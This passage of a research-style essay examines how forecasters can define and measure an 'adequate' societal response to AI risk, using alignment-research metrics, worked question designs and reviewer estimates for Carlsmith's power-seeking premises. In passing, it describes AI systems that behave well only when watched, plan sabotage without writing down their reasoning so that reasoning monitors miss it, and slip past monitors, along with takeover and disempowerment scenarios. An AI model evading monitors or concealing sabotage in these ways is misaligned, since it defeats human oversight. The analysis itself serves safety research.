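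But restricting capabilities also gets harder over time, because training keeps getting cheaper and governments would have to police ever smaller developers. The restrictions may not last, so slower deployment is most useful if institutions use the time to adapt.

### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2040, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users of AI, while the most aggressive ones would set the pace of adoption. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their institutions. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer briefly withdrew it, but millions of people then went back to asking it questions.

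The more important reply is that AI companies can adopt a new model the day it is ready, because they face little regulation and know how to use AI. If AI speeds up their research, caution in hospitals does not delay the next capability level. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, traces the disagreement to this point. One side imagines superintelligence emerging in relative isolation in a laboratory, while the other expects progress to need constant feedback from real-world use.

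In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, members of both camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems at least as good as the best people at virtually everything people can do. They also agreed that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them within the next decade. Both camps therefore accept that ordinary institutions could stop being enough at some level of capability. They disagree mainly about when AI will reach that level and whether laboratory research alone can get it there.

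They even agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and their examples included data centres and technology companies. This would imply a limit on what agents may do inside an AI company. Such a limit would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the danger comes from deployment, because an agent that runs a company's research computers is deployed even if no customers use it.

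By July 2026, Narayanan was stating the limits of his view more openly. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He still expects institutions to take decades to reorganise around AI. His team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He argues that an agent can be general-purpose, work without supervision or handle high-stakes tasks, and that for now it can combine any two of these but not all three. He also argues that even self-improving AI would not immediately cure diseases, because clinical trials take 10 to 15 years.

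These are good reasons to expect slow change in hospitals and law courts, but weaker ones to expect it in AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up about a third of a software engineer's work. If the same were true of AI researchers, even instantaneous coding and debugging would raise their output by only half, which is less than Kwa inferred. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI is helping with more than a third of the work, or that researchers have moved towards work it can help with.

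A definition of adequacy based on ordinary institutions should therefore include a measurable version of Narayanan's condition. For example, the definition might apply only until agents can complete most week-long research tasks without human help. OpenAI believes it already has an automated "research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, forecasters may need a different definition well before the decades Narayanan expects institutions to take are over.

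### Three measures of alignment research

The other candidate definition counts society's response as adequate if society does enough alignment research, whatever the pace of deployment. "Enough" can refer to the resources put into the research, the methods it produces, or evidence that the next system is safe.

Inputs such as money, staff and computing power are the easiest measures for a company to count, but outsiders would have trouble counting them. OpenAI's September figures divide its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings, but do not separate safety research from the rest. The share of inputs devoted to safety can also be misleading. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in OpenAI's Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI would have met a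 rule requiring half of a leading model's experiments to concern safety, but largely because it had paused its ordinary training. Much of the work also went into securing the computers, which does little to give a model better objectives.

Alignment research can be judged by its output, meaning methods that work on current systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety researchers have produced a great many ideas that help operators prevent accidents, such as using simple, reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. But in the joint essay, both camps agreed that alignment was unsolved even for the systems of the time, and that evaluations would often miss misalignment. A count of successful methods therefore covers only the failures that researchers know how to look for.

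The most relevant measure of adequacy, and the hardest to apply, is good evidence that the next, stronger system will be safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines an early attempt to provide such evidence. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in both internal and external use, and that this finding covered future models within a stated scope. Defining adequacy this way depends on that kind of claim about future models, and there is little experience of checking one. As of late 2025, METR (2025) was only planning to begin work on safety cases for alignment the following year.

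Such arguments can fail under review. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. If a developer's own report were sufficient, Anthropic would have met the standard in February, so a definition by result should specify who has to find the evidence convincing.

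A company can satisfy any one of these measures while failing the others. Suppose one company devotes 30% of its computing power to alignment for a year, and everything its researchers try fails. It has still met a definition based on input. At another company, a small team with almost no budget builds a monitor that catches 99% of the sabotage attempts that testers plant in the work of the company's level 2 system. The monitor is an excellent output, but nobody knows whether it would work at level 3.

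A third company spends nothing on alignment research and makes no discoveries. Its next model is only slightly stronger than the last and loses track of any plan longer than an hour, so outside testers can make a convincing case that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The company meets a definition of adequacy based on results because its model is weak. The same argument may not hold for the model after that, so such a definition has to specify the capability level it covers.

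### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Carlsmith worries that capable systems will learn to behave well only when watched, which is one reason a method might stop working as capability rises. A method can also fail if it depends on something that stronger systems no longer provide, much as the sepsis tool depended on doctors' earlier prescriptions. Some monitors, for example, read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a stronger model can plan sabotage without writing the plan down, the monitor loses its main evidence, even if it did well in earlier tests.

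Bernardi and colleagues expect that as AI systems become more capable, humans will find it harder to check the systems' output and records without help, which could lead institutions to rely on AI auditors. Researchers would then have to establish that the auditors were aligned, as they already must for the systems being audited.

Even a method that works equally well on a stronger system may leave more risk. If a system makes 10 sabotage attempts and a monitor has a 99% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches them all is about 90%. If people use the stronger system for ten times as much work and it makes 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 37%. If the stronger system is also better at hiding and the monitor catches only 90% of attempts, the chance of catching all of just 10 attempts is about 35%. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but a system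 that found one reliable way past the monitor could use it every time.

Some methods may still carry over to stronger models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers have an advantage over a model because they can examine its inside, and that AI also improves their tools. AI 2027 accepts that other ways of controlling AI can work for weaker systems, but predicts that they will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. How well a method carries over probably depends heavily on how much stronger the next model is. Evidence from one model is a better guide to a slightly stronger successor than to one several doublings ahead, so faster progress makes the same evidence less useful.

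### Research and the time to do it

That gives alignment researchers an interest in slower progress, and slower progress is of little use unless someone does the research. Suppose that making level 3 systems safe would take 48 months of alignment research at its present speed, and that developers will reach level 3 in 12 months. Doubling the speed of the research reduces the 48 months to 24. Halving the pace of capability progress extends the 12 months to 24. Neither is enough alone, and together they are just enough. In general, if research goes k times as fast and developers take s times as long to reach level 3, researchers finish in time when

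k × s ≥ 4

So the two can partly replace each other, since multiplying either by four would also work. But if nobody does the research, k is zero and no delay is long enough. There is also a limit to how far k can rise because, as Cotton-Barratt noted, money cannot always substitute for time. Delaying public release leaves s at 1, because developers still reach level 3 in 12 months.

A slowdown can also reduce k. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will work on alignment as well as on capabilities. If a limit on internal AI use halved the speed of both, s would be 2, k would be one half, and the researchers would be no closer to finishing in time. Regulators could exempt alignment research, but they would then have to decide which experiments qualify, and companies would have a reason to label as many experiments as possible "safety work". Restricting one model also doesn't automatically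 free resources for alignment. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, researchers found other uses for most of the computing power.

Forecasters should therefore be careful with questions that offer these responses as alternatives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that developers will halve their pace and a 40% probability that alignment research will double its speed. If the two are independent, the probability of at least one is 58%, but the probability of both, which the example requires, is only 12%. A frightening incident might well prompt both, making 12% too low, but the probability of both cannot exceed 30%.

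## Writing response questions that forecasters can answer

Forecasters could defend almost any answer to the question "Will society respond adequately to AI risk?" One forecaster may be thinking of today's systems and another of systems that outperform every human researcher. It is also unclear whether a voluntary accord would count, or how much risk an adequate response may leave. The question has no deadline either, so a forecast that society will respond adequately can never be proven wrong.

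The wording also makes it easy to read "adequate" circularly, as meaning only that no catastrophe followed. Whether a response counted as adequate would then depend partly on luck, since even a response that cut the risk to 1% would be followed by a catastrophe one time in a hundred.

Surveys already collect judgements of this kind. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, report that almost all the foreign policy experts in a Council on Foreign Relations survey agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. This is useful evidence of dissatisfaction, but two experts could both agree with that statement even if one wants a rule on reporting accidents and the other wants a worldwide halt.

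### What precision costs

Carlsmith knew that his premises had a similar problem. He wrote that he had not stated them "with adequate precision to really 'forecast'" in the sense that matters for prediction markets, where somebody has to decide which bets won. He noted that two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, though one person can at least stick to a single interpretation. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, have since assigned probabilities to his premises anyway. Carlsmith encouraged others to write more precise versions, but warned that "overly-precise versions can also artificially slim down the relevant scenarios".

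The main difficulty in writing a response question is covering the different forms a response could take while keeping the question possible to settle. "Will Congress pass a law that licenses AI developers?" is easy to settle, but it leaves out a court ruling, an agreement among companies or a treaty that might do more. A question vague enough to cover all of these would be impossible to settle.

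A question can also become so exact that its answer hardly matters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives an example from the forecasting website Metaculus. More than 1,300 forecasters there put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but thought the definition "so watered down that it doesn't mean much for policy".

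Asking several narrow questions about one broad subject can reduce the loss. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, did this with three scenarios for the AI industry and US-China relations. The center picked measures that would move differently in each scenario, such as the level of trade between the two countries, and asked a crowd of about 1,000 people to forecast them.

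Another option is to let people judge cases that the rules do not foresee. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, proposes a "resolution council" that would use its own judgement where no clear source could settle a question. Forecasters might then start predicting the council's opinions instead of events, much as they might predict managers' decisions when a company defines "adequate". A council therefore seems safest as a last resort.

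### The procedure

The definition of the adequacy threshold suggests how to divide the bad question into parts that forecasters can answer.

1. Fix a capability trigger, an observable event that shows AI systems have reached the level of interest, and give it a deadline.
2. Write a response scale of concrete actions, and choose the date on which to compare the actual response with it.
3. Ask for the probability of each step on the scale, given the trigger.
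4. Ask separately for the remaining risk at each step, over a stated period.
5. Write resolution criteria that an informed stranger could apply without asking the author what they meant.

This list leaves out the tolerated risk so that people who tolerate 0.1% and people who tolerate 5% can use the same forecasts, comparing the remaining risks with their own limits. A panel can also state its own limit, as long as it does so separately. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts in its survey saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. A respondent who revised either their risk estimate or their limit might change their answer.

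Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* uses a response scale. About 13 forecasters gave an 89% chance that the United States would deny trained models to at least some entities and an 85% chance that it would deny them to some countries, up to 99. They gave a 10% chance of a ban covering 100 countries or more, and a 3% chance of a total ban with secret licences or no new licences. If they had been asked whether the restrictions would be "adequate", their answers could have ranged from 3% to 89%, depending on which step each forecaster had in mind. The scale doesn't measure how much risk would remain after each step, which is also needed to judge adequacy.

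### From a bad question to a usable one

Suppose whoever asked the bad question mainly wants to know whether the US government will control AI systems that can do most AI research. Rewriting it as "Will the United States regulate advanced AI before 2030?" would add a country and a date, but almost any rule would count as regulation, and forecasters would still have to guess how capable the systems will be.

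A better attempt is "If AI can do most AI research, will the United States require licences within a year?", which specifies a trigger and an action. But people could argue for months about whether AI "can do most AI research", and a licence to sell products would count as a "yes" even if it placed no limits on what companies did internally. The yes-or-no form also loses information, because someone who expects strict reporting rules and someone who expects nothing would both answer "no".

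The usable version is triggered if, before 1 January 2030, METR or the British government's AI Security Institute reports that one AI model completed at least half of a set of AI research tasks without human help. The set must contain at least 20 tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours or more. The question is void if neither organisation reports this in time. Otherwise, the response date is exactly twelve months after the report comes out, and the scale describes what is in force in the United States on that date.

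| Step | Measure in force on the response date |
|---|---|
| None | None of the measures below |
| Weak | Federal law requires developers to report serious AI incidents to a federal agency within 30 days, including incidents during internal use |
| Medium | Federal law forbids developers to use a new model, even internally, until a federal agency has approved the results of independent tests |
| Strong | An agreement with China caps the computing power of training runs, and inspectors from each country can visit the other's data centres |

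"Developers" are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the medium step applies to every new model above that threshold. The response counts as the highest step it satisfies, even if a lower measure is missing. Without that rule, an agreement with China would count as no response if Congress had not passed a reporting law.

Forecasters first estimate the chance that the trigger occurs before 2030. They then suppose that it does, and estimate the chance of at least a weak response, at least a medium one and a strong one. Finally, for each of the four steps, they estimate the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population in the ten years after the response date, supposing that the response stays at that step. (Even this definition slims down the scenarios, because it leaves out a takeover in which AI systems keep everyone alive but permanently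 out of power.)

To see how the answers are useful, suppose the trigger corresponds to level 2 in the invented example and forecasters give the figures from that example.

| Response | Chance of exactly this response | Remaining risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Weak | 30% | 5% | 1.50% |
| Medium | 50% | 1% | 0.50% |
| Strong | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
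| Total | 100% | | 3.01% |

Someone with a 1% limit still gets a 60% probability of an adequate response. But the table gives a total risk of about 3%, and roughly five-sixths of that comes from cases where the response is weaker than medium. A single probability of adequacy would not show that ensuring a medium response would cut the total risk by about two-thirds, while moving from a medium response to a strong one would barely affect it.

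### Letting a stranger settle it

Decision analysts check a question's wording with the clairvoyance test. They imagine someone who can see every future fact but refuses to interpret vague words. If this clairvoyant could not settle the question, its author needs to rewrite it. For example, a clairvoyant could count the research tasks that a model completed but could not decide whether Congress had passed "meaningful" safety rules.

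The worked question fails the test in at least one place, because "in force" is ambiguous. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* is stricter, counting only controls that take effect within a stated period beginning at midnight on 4 November 2025, so an announcement is not enough. But its background notes describe an existing rule on AI exports that the US Commerce Department had indicated it would not enforce and had not formally rescinded by 21 October 2025. A clairvoyant would not know whether to call such a rule "in force". The worked question should therefore exclude any law that the responsible agency has publicly declined to enforce, and any law under court suspension on the response date.

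Exact criteria can also exclude an event that most people would consider relevant. In a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

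Other questions would have treated the same kind of order differently. *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, counts restrictions that reduce the number of people with access, whether or not the model has been released. The deadline matters just as much. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), which concerned the connections that let other software use generative AI, gave a 1.9% chance of a restriction before 2026. The June order came less than six months after that deadline.

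Each of these criteria is valid. Blocking a release shows that a regulator can act before the public is exposed, while withdrawing a released model shows that it can react afterward. Someone studying adequacy would probably want to know about both, and a response scale can include each as a separate step.

### The conditioning trap

A condition also limits a question to the worlds where that condition comes true. Like Carlsmith's fifth premise, a question that begins "After an AI failure that causes $1 trillion in damage..." leaves out the worlds where people responded to earlier warnings well enough to prevent the failure.

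In a simple example, society is equally likely to be alert or sluggish. An alert society would respond strongly to a trillion-dollar failure 80% of the time and a sluggish one 20% of the time, for an average of 50%. But an alert society lets such a failure happen only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for a sluggish one. Five in six of the worlds where the failure happens are therefore sluggish, and the chance of a strong response in those worlds where it happens is 30%. A forecaster who pictures an average society facing the failure will say 50%, which is too high. Someone who reads the 30% as a measure of how society handles warnings in general will be too pessimistic, because the question excludes most of the cases where society succeeded.

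A smaller trigger reduces the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event could happen whether society is alert or sluggish, and it is likely enough that the question would probably not be void.

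A question that depends on a capability trigger also covers only the futures in which the trigger occurs. If governments responded so strongly that AI never reached the trigger in the worked question, the question would be void. Question writers therefore have good reason to ask for the probability of the trigger, and to add a question about whether the strong measure will be in force by 2030 if the trigger has not occurred.

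A less obvious version of the trap affects estimates of remaining risk, because governments are more likely to act when AI looks dangerous. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. With no response, the risk is 1% if it is easy and 20% if it is hard, and a strong response would halve the risk in either case. Governments respond strongly in 5% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones, and do nothing in the rest. The average risk is then about 9.4% in cases with a strong response and 4.3% in cases without one. A forecaster who correctly answered "What is the risk if governments respond strongly?" would therefore give a figure more than twice the risk in cases without a response, even though responding halves the risk.

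The worked question must therefore add that the AI systems are equally dangerous at every step, as if the response had been chosen at random. A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raised a related difficulty. If astronomers expected to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but deflection would still be necessary. The useful figure is the risk without any deflection. This reader thought no such baseline exists for AI, because companies already make their systems controllable in order to make products that work. The objection is fair if the lowest step on the scale is no response at all. That step should instead mean whatever companies would do for commercial reasons, plus the laws in force when the forecaster answers.

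### Studies that used parts of the method

Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that develops forecasting methods, tested a way to find good triggers (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, who named events that would greatly change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, although the forecaster could assume that an earlier event had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with written resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

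The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is high when an event is reasonably likely and would greatly change the forecaster's estimate. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Their highest-scoring question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.13% for a platform question about restrictions on computing power. It seems, then, that these superforecasters would learn from society's response, at least in combination with a disaster. However, the sample was very small, at eight people. A single question about both events also cannot show whether the deaths or the poor response would do more to change forecasters' minds, which is why the procedure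 separates them.

Some of the criteria show how much work it takes to make a vague fear exact. One question, about AI systems taking over administrative powers, would resolve positively if, for example, AI systems in some country prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. These criteria are exact enough that a clairvoyant could say whether they had been met. The researchers regarded the labour required as the method's main limitation, and suggested writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

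In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to look for questions that could settle their disagreement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best short-term questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

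The researchers concluded that the sceptics and the worried group disagreed partly because they had different expectations of "how adequately" society would respond to the dangers of advanced AI. The sceptics may have expected a stronger response than the worried group did, or thought a weaker one would be enough. Asking both groups how likely each response was, and separately how much risk would remain under it, would have shown which explanation was right.

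*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full procedure. In the study, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates assuming various AI capabilities, and again assuming various safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the design and results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

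| What the experts supposed | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| No particular condition | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same capability, with safeguards on AI models and legally required screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The last two rows show the remaining risk under two responses at the same capability level. Someone who tolerated 0.5% a year would call the safeguards adequate, while someone who wanted the risk no higher than the original 0.3% would not. To get a response probability, the researchers would also need to estimate the chance that companies and governments adopt the safeguards. If that chance were 30%, the overall risk at this capability level would be about 1%, much closer to the risk without safeguards than to the risk with them.

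The study also shows why a capability trigger works better than a date. Most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and a partner organisation, SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A question about "the risk in 2028" that specified no capability would have drawn answers about much weaker systems than those that already existed. The experts' answers about what would follow from that capability did not depend on when they expected it.

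The institute's largest continuing project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2026 forecasts about restrictions on releases. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a series of monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years if AI progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. These forecasts specify the capability level, at least roughly, but not the response. Some forecasters wrote that earlier warning events would lead to protective rules before so many people died, so their answers already included a guess about the response. The 5% is therefore closer to the total in the worked question's table than to the remaining risk on any one row.

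The forecasters' reasons in the question about restricting releases also help in writing a scale. Forecasters who expected a late restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action. Those who expected an early one cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Both groups thought voluntary restraint mattered, although it would not count under the resolution criteria. A scale that covers only governments may rate a response as "none" when companies have done a good deal.

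Even a carefully run panel can have trouble with wording. An earlier LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best description at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These quantities are different, because someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" should put the chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" at zero. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed that similar wordings of this question call for different numbers, and the institute corrected its report.

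### Whether governments should use the answers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on the results of such forecasts, though they would not object to any of this as research. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject. Someone who stands to lose from a ban on openly released models can ask where the 10% came from. Scientists could justify an asteroid forecast with thousands of small impacts and a physical model, but for AI they would have only the forecasters' judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

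Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trusting the forecaster with the best record fails for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives an event's true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, which for some events exaggerates the risk ten-thousandfold. Even so, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

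This matters for the fourth step of the procedure. At level 2 in the invented example, the forecaster who never goes below 1% would give 1% for both the medium and the strong response, so the strong one would seem no more effective. Anyone with a limit of 0.5% would then wrongly conclude that no response on the scale was adequate, and could not detect the mistake from a track record.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that everyone in the debate makes predictions, and that numbers are clearer than words. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves called for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and that people interpret words like "negligible" very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. Hickman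 is right on this point, because a claim that a policy raises the risk is an estimate of remaining risk, with or without a number.

Hickman also defended forecasts of events with few precedents. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good record, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasters can do well in geopolitics. Invasions have happened before, and forecasters learned within weeks whether Russia would invade.

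Conditional forecasts need checking, as another of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. In it, someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. A panel's organizers can catch such errors by adding up the conditional answers, each weighted by the chance of its condition, and comparing the total with the forecaster's overall estimate.

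Some evidence suggests that better information brings forecasters' estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* followed up the biological study with forecasts about a trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After forecasters saw the results and one another's answers, the range of their estimates of epidemic risk narrowed noticeably. But seeing what others thought may itself have brought the estimates closer together, and closer agreement does not show that they became more accurate. No comparable trial exists for a permanent loss of human control.

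The procedure does not settle this dispute, but it limits the dispute to the remaining risks. Whether Congress will pass a testing law within a year of some event is an ordinary political forecast that people can check against what Congress does. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting of this general kind, including forecasts of AI's political effects, and Narayanan co-wrote the first LEAP report. A government that accepts their objection could still use the response probabilities, but would have to choose the adequate step on other grounds, for example by requiring that the rules cover companies' internal use of AI.

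A government could also use the whole range of estimates instead of the median. If forecasters' estimates of the remaining risk at level 2 ranged from a tenth of the example's figures to ten times them, a medium response would leave a risk of between 0.1% and 10%, and a strong one between 0.01% and 1%. Only the strong response would stay within a 1% limit on every estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would see the disagreement among forecasters as a reason not to impose the strong response, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Another reader of their essay replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that policies should be helpful on balance in that case too.

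## Comparing estimates that used different thresholds

Most published estimates of AI risk come from people who answered much looser questions. Each person gave a single number based on their own unstated assumption about how society would respond. Two such numbers can differ greatly even when the forecasters disagree only about what the question means.

Carlsmith's premises make a good test case because many people have assigned probabilities to them. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review his draft, and he published most of their answers, with some of his replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviews date from 2021 to 2023, so some reviewers may now think differently.

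### The reviewers' figures

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that if AI systems have already caused over $1 trillion in damage by seeking power, this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith gave this a probability of 40%, Ben Garfinkel 30%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, 20%. Lifland gave it 80% and Kokotajlo 95%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that their median for this premise in May 2023 was 5%.

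| Forecaster | Premise 4: trillion-dollar failure | Premise 5: disempowerment | Chance of both, given premises 1–3 | Carlsmith's total with only premise 5 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 3.9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5.1% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 10.3% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 12.2% |

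The last column keeps Carlsmith's other five figures and replaces only his 40%. The total then ranges from about 0.6% to about 12%, so changing the estimate for this one premise can turn a fairly small risk into an alarming one. Replacing his figure for premise 4 as well widens the range, which then runs from about 0.25% with the superforecasters' figures to about 17% with Kokotajlo's.

It is safer to compare people by the probability they give to both premises together. One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave premise 5 a probability of 90%, which looks nearly as pessimistic as Kokotajlo's estimate. But this reviewer gave premise 4 only 10%, out of optimism that warning shots and corrective feedback would prevent failures on the scale it describes. The combined probability is 9%, lower than Aschenbrenner's. The 90% is so high because it assumes premise 4 is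 true, which would mean the reviewer's optimism had already proved wrong.

Garfinkel disliked the division for another reason, writing in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he could not tell what sort of trillion-dollar failure to imagine. It could be a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak, or a bad policy that slowed economic growth, and some of these would be much more worrying signs of a coming takeover than others. He would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated the chance of disempowerment directly.

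The superforecasters thought the danger more likely to arise than Carlsmith did. They gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, compared with his 65%, 80% and 40%. Together, their figures imply a 42% chance that all three are true, twice his 21%. Yet they put the chance that such systems would go on to disempower humanity at about a twentieth of his. Their optimism must therefore concern what happens once people can build dangerous systems. It could be optimism about society, but it could equally reflect a belief that the systems would not be very capable. A median of many people's answers has no single line of reasoning behind it. Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, although the result made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

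### Totals that do not match their parts

Even a single forecaster's figures can conflict. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but they said 1% when asked directly for the overall probability. Some of this gap may be arithmetic, because a product of medians need not equal the median of each person's product. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said this somewhat surprised him because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent.

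All three products are lower than the direct estimates. One explanation is what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and they often don't fully assume that the earlier premises are true, so each extra step lowers the product. In an example from another commenter on the reviews, a forecaster adds ten premises that are practically certain, such as that the universe has not already ended, and, out of modesty, gives each one only 99%. The estimate falls by about a tenth, although the forecaster has learned nothing.

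Nate Soares of MIRI took this objection furthest. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he merged the later premises into one and gave 95% to the claim that deployed, misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's last three figures multiply to 25%. Soares's three remaining premises gave 77%, which he thought was a bit low.

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it arrived by then, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. A reader could therefore quote 0.2%, 1% or 2.4% as the superforecasters' estimate, but the 2.4% figure covers a different kind of system and 130 more years.

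### The responses behind the numbers

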